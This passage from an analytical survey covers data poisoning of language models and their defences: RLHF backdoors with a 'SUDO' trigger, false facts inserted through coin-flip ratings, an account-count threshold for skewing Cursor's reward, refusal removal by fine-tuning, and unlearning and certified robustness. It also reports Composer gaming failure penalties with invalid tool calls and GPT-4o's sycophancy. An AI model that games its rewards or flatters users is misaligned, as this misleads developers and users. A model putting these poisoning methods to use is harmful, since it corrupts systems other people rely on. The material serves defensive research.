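OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026) says that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) introduced a similar setting for its chatbot, Claude. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that the company would train on data from individual users of its coding assistant, Copilot. All three exclude business customers' data, at least by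 default.

Cursor, a code editor, retrains its models much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from which suggestions people accept. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent.

| Product | What may enter training | Stated timing |
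|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | Conversations, unless the user opts out | No schedule |
| Claude, personal accounts | Chats and coding sessions, if the user allows it | No schedule; data kept for five years |
| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | Prompts, outputs, surrounding code and ratings, unless the user opts out | From April 24, 2026; no schedule |
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours per training step |
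| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to the agent's work | A new version as often as every five hours |

Cursor's models are close to being online learners in the strict sense, while ChatGPT changes more slowly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, then its main chat model. Longer gaps between updates give the developer more time to notice a group of accounts acting together, and give the attacker fewer chances to see what worked and try again.

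The filtering these companies describe mostly protects privacy. OpenAI reduces the amount of personal information in its training data, and Anthropic filters or obscures sensitive data. Neither step would remove a false claim about a company or an animal. Jackson and colleagues test each new version of Composer before releasing it, which should catch a general decline but could easily miss a change that affects one programming library.

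Filters can also distort training without any attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

Honest ratings can do harm too, because a large number of raters cancels out individual quirks but not a preference that many of them share. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Nobody had attacked the model, but OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. It began restoring the previous version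 three days after completing the release.

### Poisoned instructions and preferences

How much harm a user can do depends partly on which parts of a training example the user controls. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) let the attacker control both the input and the answer. They fine-tuned language models on ten text classification datasets with about 500 examples each, and added 100 negative texts that mentioned James Bond but were labelled "positive". A model with 3 billion parameters then misclassified 92.8 per cent of negative texts mentioning Bond, averaged over thirteen tasks that were not in its training data. When the poisoned examples were labelled correctly, the rate was 55.6 per cent with 100 examples and 77.6 per cent with 400.

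To choose the texts, Wan and colleagues reasoned from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If s is the total for a text and the trigger phrase appears n times, training on that text with the label "positive" raises the trigger's weight in proportion to

n / (1 + e^s)

A text that looks positive (s = 3) contributes 0.05 per mention of the trigger, while one that looks negative (s = −3) contributes 0.95, about twenty times as much. The most effective poison therefore mentions the trigger often and otherwise looks mislabeled.

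This also makes the poison easier to find, because a model has a high loss on poison it hasn't learned yet. When loss was measured after two passes through the data, removing the 6.3 per cent of training examples with the highest loss eliminated half the poison, and retraining on the rest reduced the misclassification rate to 35.2 per cent. But after six passes the model had learned it, and Wan and colleagues would have had to remove 53.2 per cent of the data to eliminate half the poison. This is a problem for repeated fine-tuning, because if a developer screens new logs with a version that has already learned similar poison, the new poison may look normal, as the chaff did in the boiling frog attack.

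*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attacker with less control. Annotators write prompts and pick the better of two answers. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then trains on its own answers to get high scores from the reward model. The attacker is an annotator who adds "SUDO" to harmful prompts and picks the more harmful answer.

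The reward model was easy to mislead. Without poison, a 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the safer answer higher in 73.3 per cent of test pairs containing the trigger. Poisoning 0.5 per cent of the comparisons (about 212) lowered this to 42.5 per cent. The language model was harder to corrupt. It reliably obeyed harmful requests with the trigger only when the attacker supplied about 5 per cent of the comparisons (some 2,100). This is probably because the attacker no longer judges any answers in the second stage, so the poison can affect the language model only through the reward model. Rando and Tramèr also assume that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts in that stage and doesn't check the labels.

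### Inserting false claims through ratings

An ordinary chatbot user can't write the chatbot's answers or choose which two answers to compare. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. The attacker asks the chatbot to flip a coin and give a true statement for heads and a false one for tails, then gives a thumbs up whenever the false one appears. Both statements need to be reasonably likely, because the attacker can't reward a false statement the chatbot never makes, and rewarding one it always makes changes little.

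In the main experiments, 200 of 2,000 training examples came from this simulated attacker. One false claim was that a "wag" is an African jungle animal. A 7-billion-parameter model originally chose this claim over the correct answer in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. After training, it did so in 51 per cent, or 65 per cent if the attacker had also put the question "What is a Wag?" in the prompts. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

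The claim rarely appeared when the researchers asked an open question instead, which is how most people use a chatbot. Hillel and colleagues had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 examples to get false answers 16 per cent of the time. Insecure code was easier to produce, and the original 200 examples were enough to make the model switch off a security check on web connections in 60 per cent of its programs. The researchers suggest that teaching a model a new fact is harder than making it prefer something it can already do. They report comparable effects with another common training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which produced the false claim in 5 per cent of open answers.

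A single user with a few hundred ratings might well influence a model's choice between answers it could already plausibly give, but these results don't show that the user could insert any claim they liked into a chatbot that everyone uses. The researchers could not train GPT-5 on the ratings. They only checked that it would follow the coin-flip instruction, which it did, giving the false statement 43 per cent of the time.

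Newer experiments also had mixed results. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes models trained on preference data in which 10 per cent of the pairs favoured hostile remarks about AI. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this carried over only partly to new prompts. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on 8 per cent of the preference pairs made Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, give the attacker's answer 79.8 per cent of the time on one task. Both attacks also used a much larger share of the data than one user of a popular product would normally supply.

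However, the relevant share may be the attacker's share of one narrow topic. Jain gives a simplified version of Cursor's reward, with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If people accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to show suggestions that people accept more than a quarter of the time. If honest programmers accept an insecure suggestion 10 per cent of the time and an attacker's accounts always accept it, the acceptance rate is p = 0.1 + 0.9a, where a is the attacker's share of the people who see it. This exceeds 0.25 once a is above one sixth. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, but if only 60 people a day see this suggestion, the attacker needs to control only 11 of those accounts. This is only an illustration, because Cursor's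 real reward is more complicated and the model would also learn from similar suggestions elsewhere.

### Customers who train a model to misbehave

Some companies host models on their servers and let customers fine-tune them on examples the customers provide. A customer can weaken or remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.

This is a causative attack by the Berkeley definition, because the customer uses training data to change what the model learns. But a hospital that uploads radiology reports has the same influence over its own copy of the model. The company sells that influence as a service, so an attacker differs from other customers only in what they want the model to do and whether the company's rules allow it.

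The causative game still fits if the company is the defender. The company chooses H, which includes the starting model and any checks on uploaded files, and the customer chooses A_train. The cost C is high when the trained model helps with something the company forbids. But there is no honest data to contaminate, so the contamination rate is 100 per cent, and a learning procedure that tolerates a few bad examples doesn't help. "Poisoning" is also a slightly odd word for this, because the model is learning exactly what its trainer wants it to learn. It is more accurate to call it a causative attack on the company's restrictions, limited to one customer's copy. A jailbreak may have the same result, but it is exploratory, and the user has to include it in the context each time.

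The classification changes if someone other than the customer wrote the harmful examples. If the customer bought the data from a contractor who hid a backdoor in it, the customer is the victim of ordinary data poisoning. The harm can also spread beyond the customer's copy of the model if the customer shares the data with the developer. OpenAI lets customers opt in to sharing their fine-tuning data, which may then inform the training of its own models.

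### Whether poison fades or builds up

Clean data can dilute poisoned data within one round of training or in the rounds that follow. For a single round, Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. One of their attacks promoted false financial news, such as a 9 per cent fall in the stock market. The model chose the false news in 34 per cent of multiple-choice questions before the attack, and in 73 per cent after training on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 10,000 clean ones. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while most clean feedback is about something else and doesn't counteract them.

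Rando and Tramèr reached the opposite conclusion about preference data. Training twice on data with 3 per cent poison had less effect than training once on data with 5 per cent, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. They take this as a sign that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. But the second pass repeated the same prompts, which may teach a model less than new ones would, so the evidence for this is fairly weak.

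For later rounds of fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues cite several studies of clean fine-tuning as a remedy that takes few resources, but also evidence that some poison survives it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, only a backdoor designed to last kept its effect after clean training on a sentiment task, then programming and mathematics. In both papers, the attacker acts only before the clean training begins, whereas a chatbot user can send more poison in every round.

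A simple model shows why this matters. Let e_t be the effect of the poison on version t, in percentage points. Suppose each round of training keeps a fraction λ of the old effect, and the attacker's new messages add an amount a:

e_(t+1) = λe_t + a

The table uses a = 10 and starts from a clean model.

| | After round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
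| λ = 0.5, attacker stops after round 1 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5, attacker continues | 10 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 20 |
| λ = 0.9, attacker stops after round 1 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 7.3 | 0 |
| λ = 0.9, attacker continues | 10 | 19 | 27.1 | 34.4 | 100 |

Poison can therefore either fade or build up in the same system, depending on whether the attacker continues. The long-run effect of a continuing attack is a/(1 − λ), which depends heavily on λ. If each round of training removes four fifths of the old effect, λ is 0.2, and continuing the attack adds at most a quarter to the effect of a single round. If the poison keeps nearly all its effect from one round to the next, λ is close to 1, and repeated poisoning would keep adding to the effect until the model's performance could hardly get worse.

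In practice, λ probably varies with the subject. If honest users often discuss a subject, their data will contradict a false claim about it, but hardly anyone will correct a claim about wags. The amount a may also grow. Once a model sometimes gives the false answer unprompted, the attacker no longer needs the coin-flip instruction, and honest users who don't know the answer is false may approve it too.

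All of this assumes that each version starts from the previous one. Jackson and colleagues train Composer roughly this way, adjusting the current model's parameters in each cycle. OpenAI described a different procedure in 2025, in which post-training starts from a pretrained base model. Under that procedure, a new version doesn't inherit poison from the previous version's parameters, unless the previous version wrote or graded some of the new training data. But if the developer kept the poisoned logs and trains each new version on them, the poison returns at full strength every time, however long ago the attacker stopped.

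## Four criteria for drawing the line, and what each means for repair

A poisoned rating left while a chatbot is in use counts as an attack on training under some criteria but not others. Researchers have used at least four, sometimes implicitly: when the attacker acts, whether the parameters change, what the attacker can write to, and whether the effect outlasts the attacker's input and reaches other people.

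### What each criterion means

Under the timing criterion, an attack is causative if the attacker acts before the model's training ends, and exploratory if the attacker acts afterwards. The best argument for this criterion is that different people are usually responsible for training and deployment. One team can screen the training data and another can monitor the finished product, so the timing of an attack suggests who could have stopped it. The clearest counterexample is an attacker who records a detector's training traffic to plan a later intrusion. This attacker acts before training ends but does not change what the detector learns. The criterion also gives no clear answer for online learners, whose training never ends.

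Under the parameter criterion, an attack is causative if the model's parameters differ from those the same training would have produced without the attacker. Such a change matters because one set of parameters usually serves every user. A developer can fairly easily check for changes after release by comparing the weights in use with a saved copy, but this can't reveal poison already in the copy. The criterion misses attacks on the nearest-neighbour classifier, which an attacker can poison even though it has no trained parameters.

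Under the access criterion, which is closest to the Berkeley definition, an attack is causative if the attacker can add to or alter the data the system uses to form its rule for judging inputs. A defender can apply this criterion before any attack by listing who can write to what and removing access that nobody needs. But access isn't always enough to classify an attack, since someone who edits a public web page has the same access whether a developer trains on the page, a chatbot finds it through search, or no system ever reads it.

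By the persistence criterion, an attack is causative if it changes the system's answers to other people's inputs after the system has finished processing the attacker's. This describes the harm directly, and outsiders can check for it by comparing answers before and after the attack, as with Tay. The clearest counterexample is a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase. Backdoors are a standard example of poisoning, but if the attacker uses the phrase only in their own requests, nobody else gets a different answer.

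The two parts of this criterion, how long an effect lasts and whom it reaches, can also vary independently. A false entry in one person's private memory may last for months without affecting anyone else. In test-time adaptation, a manipulated input can change the answers other people get, but the effect may end with the batch.

### Eight attacks

The table applies the criteria to eight attacks. "Yes" means that the attack is causative by that criterion. In these examples, the good-word message goes to a filter that is never retrained, and the dictionary attack goes to one that is retrained every week. The backdoor comes from poisoned training data and has a secret trigger, the web page enters a pretraining corpus, and the developer trains on the rating.

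| Attack | Timing | Parameters | Access | Persistence | Do the criteria agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good-word message | No | No | No | No | Yes: exploratory |
| Dictionary attack | Yes, for the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: causative |
| Backdoor | Yes, but the attacker acts again later | Yes | Yes | Lasts, but may reach nobody else | **No** |
| Planted web page | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: causative |
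| Corrupted example in a prompt | No | No | Yes, if the model takes its rule from the examples | Only if other people's queries use the same prompt | **No** |
| Planted index document | No | No | Disputed | Yes | **No** |
| Planted memory | No | No | Yes, if the agent uses its records as examples | Yes, if users share the memory | **No** |
| Poisoned rating | Yes, for the next version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: causative |

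The timing and parameter criteria give the same results here because all the systems in the table train in separate rounds. The results would differ for a model that adjusts its parameters to each batch of inputs long after its developer finished training it.

Most of the disagreement is about whether text stored outside the parameters counts as something the system has learned. If it does, planted memories and index documents belong with attacks on training. Backdoors are a separate problem because the attacker acts twice, and one criterion may describe the first act while another describes the second.

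The answers also depend on assumptions about how the system is used, so they can change even when the attacker does nothing differently. If the owner retrains the filter on the good-word message, that message's row becomes identical to the dictionary attack's. If a chatbot finds the web page through live search, the page belongs in the row for index documents.

### Naming the part that changes

The description in this subsection is original analysis and doesn't come from any of the papers cited. Let s be the state of a system, meaning everything it has stored that can affect its answers. When an input x arrives, the system gives the answer F(s, x), and its state becomes U(s, x). Inputs include users' questions, but also crawled pages, ratings and new training files. For a chatbot, the state has at least four parts:

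s = (w, D, M, c)

Here w stands for the parameters, D for the retrieval index, M for the memory and c for the current context.

An attack is causative for a given part of the state over a given period if, at the end of the period, that part differs from what it would have been without the attacker's inputs. An attack that probes the system or exploits its errors without causing such a difference is exploratory for that part and period. Training usually involves random choices, so for w the comparison is between the range of models that training could produce with the attacker's inputs and the range it could produce without them.

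Suppose somebody posts a false article on Monday, a chatbot's search index includes it by Tuesday, and a developer pretrains a new version of the chatbot on the article the following year. Over the first week, the attack is causative relative to the index and exploratory relative to the parameters. Over two years, it is also causative relative to the parameters. Planting a backdoor is causative relative to the parameters, while using the trigger later is exploratory.

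This description separates questions of fact from questions about words. Two people who disagree about whether a planted document is "poisoning" can agree that it changed D but not w. Several existing definitions also become special cases. For example, NIST's data poisoning is roughly an attack that is causative relative to w while the developer is training the model. The description also helps with repair, because it identifies the part that the operator has to restore.

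However, this description no longer gives each attack a single label. Every input is causative relative to the context while the model reads it, so calling an attack "causative" conveys very little unless the speaker also names the part and the period. The description also doesn't separate learning from storage. Editing a chatbot's system prompt changes the chatbot's state, but most people wouldn't say the chatbot has learned anything.

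The criterion also sets no minimum size of effect. One ordinary spam message slightly changes the scores of a filter that retrains on it, so a defender would have to decide how large a change in the answers matters. Outsiders can't usually inspect the state of a commercial system, so they may not be able to tell which label applies.

### Deleting stored text

Repair is easiest when an attack has changed only the context. The context ends with the session, and if the system saved nothing from it, the next session starts clean. The operator may still have to deal with what the system did during the attack, such as a payment an agent made to the attacker.

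A planted document stays in the index until somebody deletes it, after which searches work as though it had never been there. The hard part is finding it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a 2026 survey of attacks and defences for retrieval systems, treats tracing a bad answer back to its source as a separate stage of defence. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) distinguishes defences that act on retrieved passages at query time from cleaning the index, and suggests that an operator can use both.

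An agent's memory can be harder to clean than an index. The agent may have relied on the planted record when writing later ones, so deleting the planted record could leave its effects in place. The operator might have to restore a copy from before the attack and lose the legitimate records written since.

A model's parameters don't store a document's influence as a separate entry that can be deleted. Each training step starts from the parameters left by the previous one, so the influence of one document mixes with that of all the others. The reliable remedy is to retrain without the bad data. *Hard to Forget* (Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld) notes that this fully removes the data's influence but takes a lot of computation. For a large language model, it could mean repeating weeks of pretraining.

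### Trying to remove poison without retraining

Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the result of retraining with less computation. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning as exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. It is approximate if the two distributions are within a chosen distance of each other.

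Yoon and colleagues argue that many methods described as unlearning only stop a model from giving certain answers. They cite studies in which a little further fine-tuning brought back the supposedly forgotten information. Similarly, a backdoor that no longer works in a test may still be present, as it was after the pirate training in the replication of *Sleeper Agents*.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under conditions that favoured the defender. They gave each method the exact set of poisoned training examples and allowed it up to 10 per cent of the original training computation. The models were an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on film reviews.

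In one experiment, the researchers poisoned 1,250 of the 50,000 training images to reduce the classifier's overall accuracy. The table shows its accuracy on test images after different repairs.

| Repair | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---:|
| None | 69.6 |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2 |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7 |
| SCRUB, a method with a "teacher" and a "student" model | 84.2 |
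| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8 |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3 |
| Reversing the training steps on the poison | 10.0 |

Further training on clean images repaired most of the damage here, but it typically failed against poison aimed at one particular image. Reversing the training steps reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance in this experiment, though it helped against targeted poison in the image classifier. It didn't help in the same way with GPT-2. No method matched retraining across the attacks, so a defender would need to know the kind of poison before choosing a method.

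Pawelczyk and colleagues also found that a common test of unlearning can be misleading. This test checks whether a model's loss on a supposedly forgotten example is still suspiciously low, and most of the methods did well on it. The researchers then designed a stricter test. They added random noise ξ to some training images, ran each unlearning method, and measured how closely the model's gradient g on the original image lined up with the noise:

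I = (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

Here ε is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model retains no trace of the noise, these values average about zero. By this measure, every unlearning method tested left traces of the poison in the model.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons why unlearning failed, and support both with experiments on simpler models. Poisoned examples move the parameters further than ordinary ones, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They also seem to move the parameters in directions that clean data hardly affects. The product g_b · g_c in the earlier formula for a backdoor under fine-tuning would then be close to zero, so a small step of clean training would barely weaken the backdoor.

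### When the defender finds only some of the poison

Defenders seldom have a complete list of the poisoned examples, and without one even retraining can fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which an attacker manipulated 1 per cent of the training data, and retraining didn't remove the harm even when the defender had found and removed 80 per cent of the manipulated examples. In a set of 50,000, that would mean removing 400 manipulated examples and leaving 100 in the training data. The same could happen with a language model. If an attacker planted 1,250 documents and the developer found 1,000, the remaining 250 would be as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their gibberish backdoor.

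In the same experiments, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) removed a *BadNets*-type backdoor when the defender knew only 10 per cent of the poison. SSD weakens the parameters that matter much more to the identified examples than to the rest of the data. Every poisoned image had the same trigger, so a small sample was probably enough to find the parameters that respond to it. Pawelczyk and colleagues included SSD among the eight methods they tested, but it didn't remove their targeted poison, which has no visible trigger.

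*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on SSD for defenders who know only part of the poison, cutting the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. *MUBox* (2025) found unlearning somewhat promising when the owner has already identified the poison, but the results varied a lot with the type of attack. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that existing methods get worse quickly when the defender has identified less than 80 per cent of the manipulated data. Unlearning has had some success, but developers can't yet assume it will work on poison they don't understand.

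An attacker can also target the repair process. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes an attack by Marchant and colleagues in which deleting the poisoned data causes such large approximation errors that the owner has to retrain more often, and the harm is the extra computation this takes.

*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which the attacker puts a trigger into training examples from different classes, giving the model conflicting evidence about what the trigger means. When the model later unlearns clean examples from one class, the conflict weakens and the backdoor becomes more effective. The backdoor therefore takes effect during unlearning, which is neither the original training nor ordinary use.

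### Guarantees that count training examples

Since repair is so uncertain, it would be better to know in advance how much tampering a system can withstand. Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but each guarantee covers only a particular kind of change.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assumes that an attacker can add or remove only a limited number of training examples. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k groups based only on that example's content. The defender trains a separate classifier on each group, and the classifiers vote on every new input. Adding or removing one training example affects only one group and therefore at most one vote.

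If n₁ classifiers vote for the winning label and n₂ for the runner-up, the result can't change as long as the number of added or removed examples is at most

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

Suppose 30 of 50 classifiers vote for "stop sign" and 11 for "speed limit". Nine poisoned examples could move at most nine votes, leaving "stop sign" ahead by 21 to 20. Ties can lower the number of poisoned examples the vote can withstand by one. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it is the same as removing the old version and adding a new one.

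For at least half of the test images, the guarantee covered more than 500 added examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10, or about 0.02 per cent of its training set. If the attacker can change only labels, a variant of the method tolerates over 600 changes on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10.

This guarantee applies to one answer at a time, whereas Kearns and Li's limit concerns a learner's overall error rate. The guarantee would be very expensive for a language model. To protect an answer against 250 planted documents, the defender would need at least 500 models that all agreed, each trained on about one five-hundredth of the corpus.

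There may not be a much better general method. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this kind of voting can come within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee, provided the separate classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from their data. Recent improvements mostly cover narrower cases. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer groups by analysing the internals of the separate classifiers, but it covers only changed labels. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) reports guaranteed correct answers for 96 per cent of inputs with three poisoned examples, but it adapts an existing model with a handful of images per class, so the result isn't comparable with training on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

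### Guarantees that limit changes to an input

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take the trained classifier as given and limit how far an attacker can change its input. Their method makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label, p_B the probability of the runner-up, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The answer can't change if the attacker moves the image by less than

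R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, their positions are about 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains why this works. Moving the image by one unit changes each position by at most 1/σ, so it narrows the gap between the two positions by at most 2/σ. Dividing the original gap by 2/σ gives R.

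Changing one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness moves an image a distance of 1, and changing 100 pixels by 25 steps each moves it about as far. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee correct answers for 49 per cent of test images at a distance of 0.5, 37 per cent at 1, and 12 per cent at 3. A sticker that changed 100 pixels by 255 steps each would move the image a distance of 10, far beyond any of these.

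The method guarantees only that the answer stays the same. If poisoning has trained the classifier to label stop signs as speed-limit signs, the method may guarantee the wrong answer. The guarantee also has a small chance of error because the defender estimates the probabilities from samples. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), checking one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of classifier runs. *LipNeXt* avoids this with networks designed to limit how quickly their outputs can change, and extends the approach to models with billions of parameters. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) keeps the noise but makes the check nearly ten times faster and guarantees more correct answers than standard smoothing.

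### Guarantees that count planted passages

For retrieval systems, distance is an awkward measure because an attacker can write a whole passage from scratch. Counting corrupted passages makes more sense. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a retrieval system based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The system accepted the false claim 0.4 per cent of the time with no corrupted passages, 35.7 per cent with one, 54.0 per cent with two and 72.0 per cent with three.

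*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that limits the influence of each retrieved passage. In one version, the model answers the question separately from each of ten passages. The system counts the keywords in those answers, keeps the ones that appear often enough, and asks the model to write a final answer from them. For example, if a keyword must appear in at least two answers, and "Everest" appears in five while "Fuji" appears only in the answer based on a planted passage, the system discards "Fuji", however persuasive the passage was.

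With one planted passage among ten, RobustRAG guaranteed correct answers to 69–71 per cent of multiple-choice questions. For two sets of questions with short written answers, it guaranteed 31–38 and 26–36 per cent. These guarantees hold even if the attacker knows the whole system and can write anything in the planted passage. In tests with existing attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attacks' success rates, which could exceed 90 per cent, to 15 per cent or less.

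The guarantee is meaningful only when useful honest passages outnumber planted ones. In the main PoisonedRAG experiments, the planted texts could fill every retrieved slot, leaving no honest passages to count. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer method with a provable guarantee, samples small groups from the retrieved texts and combines their internal representations instead of counting words. Its default test also plants only one text among eight.

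### Combining guarantees against backdoors

A defender can't simply add these guarantees together, because a backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the later input. Levine and Feizi's guarantee covers the answers to one fixed input before and after poisoning, while Cohen and colleagues' requires a fixed classifier.

Voting protects against backdoors if the trigger wouldn't fool a model trained on clean data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023). *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a guarantee that holds under limited changes to both the training data and the test input. Its experiments use the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the method is still far from protecting an agent whose trigger could be any phrase on a web page.
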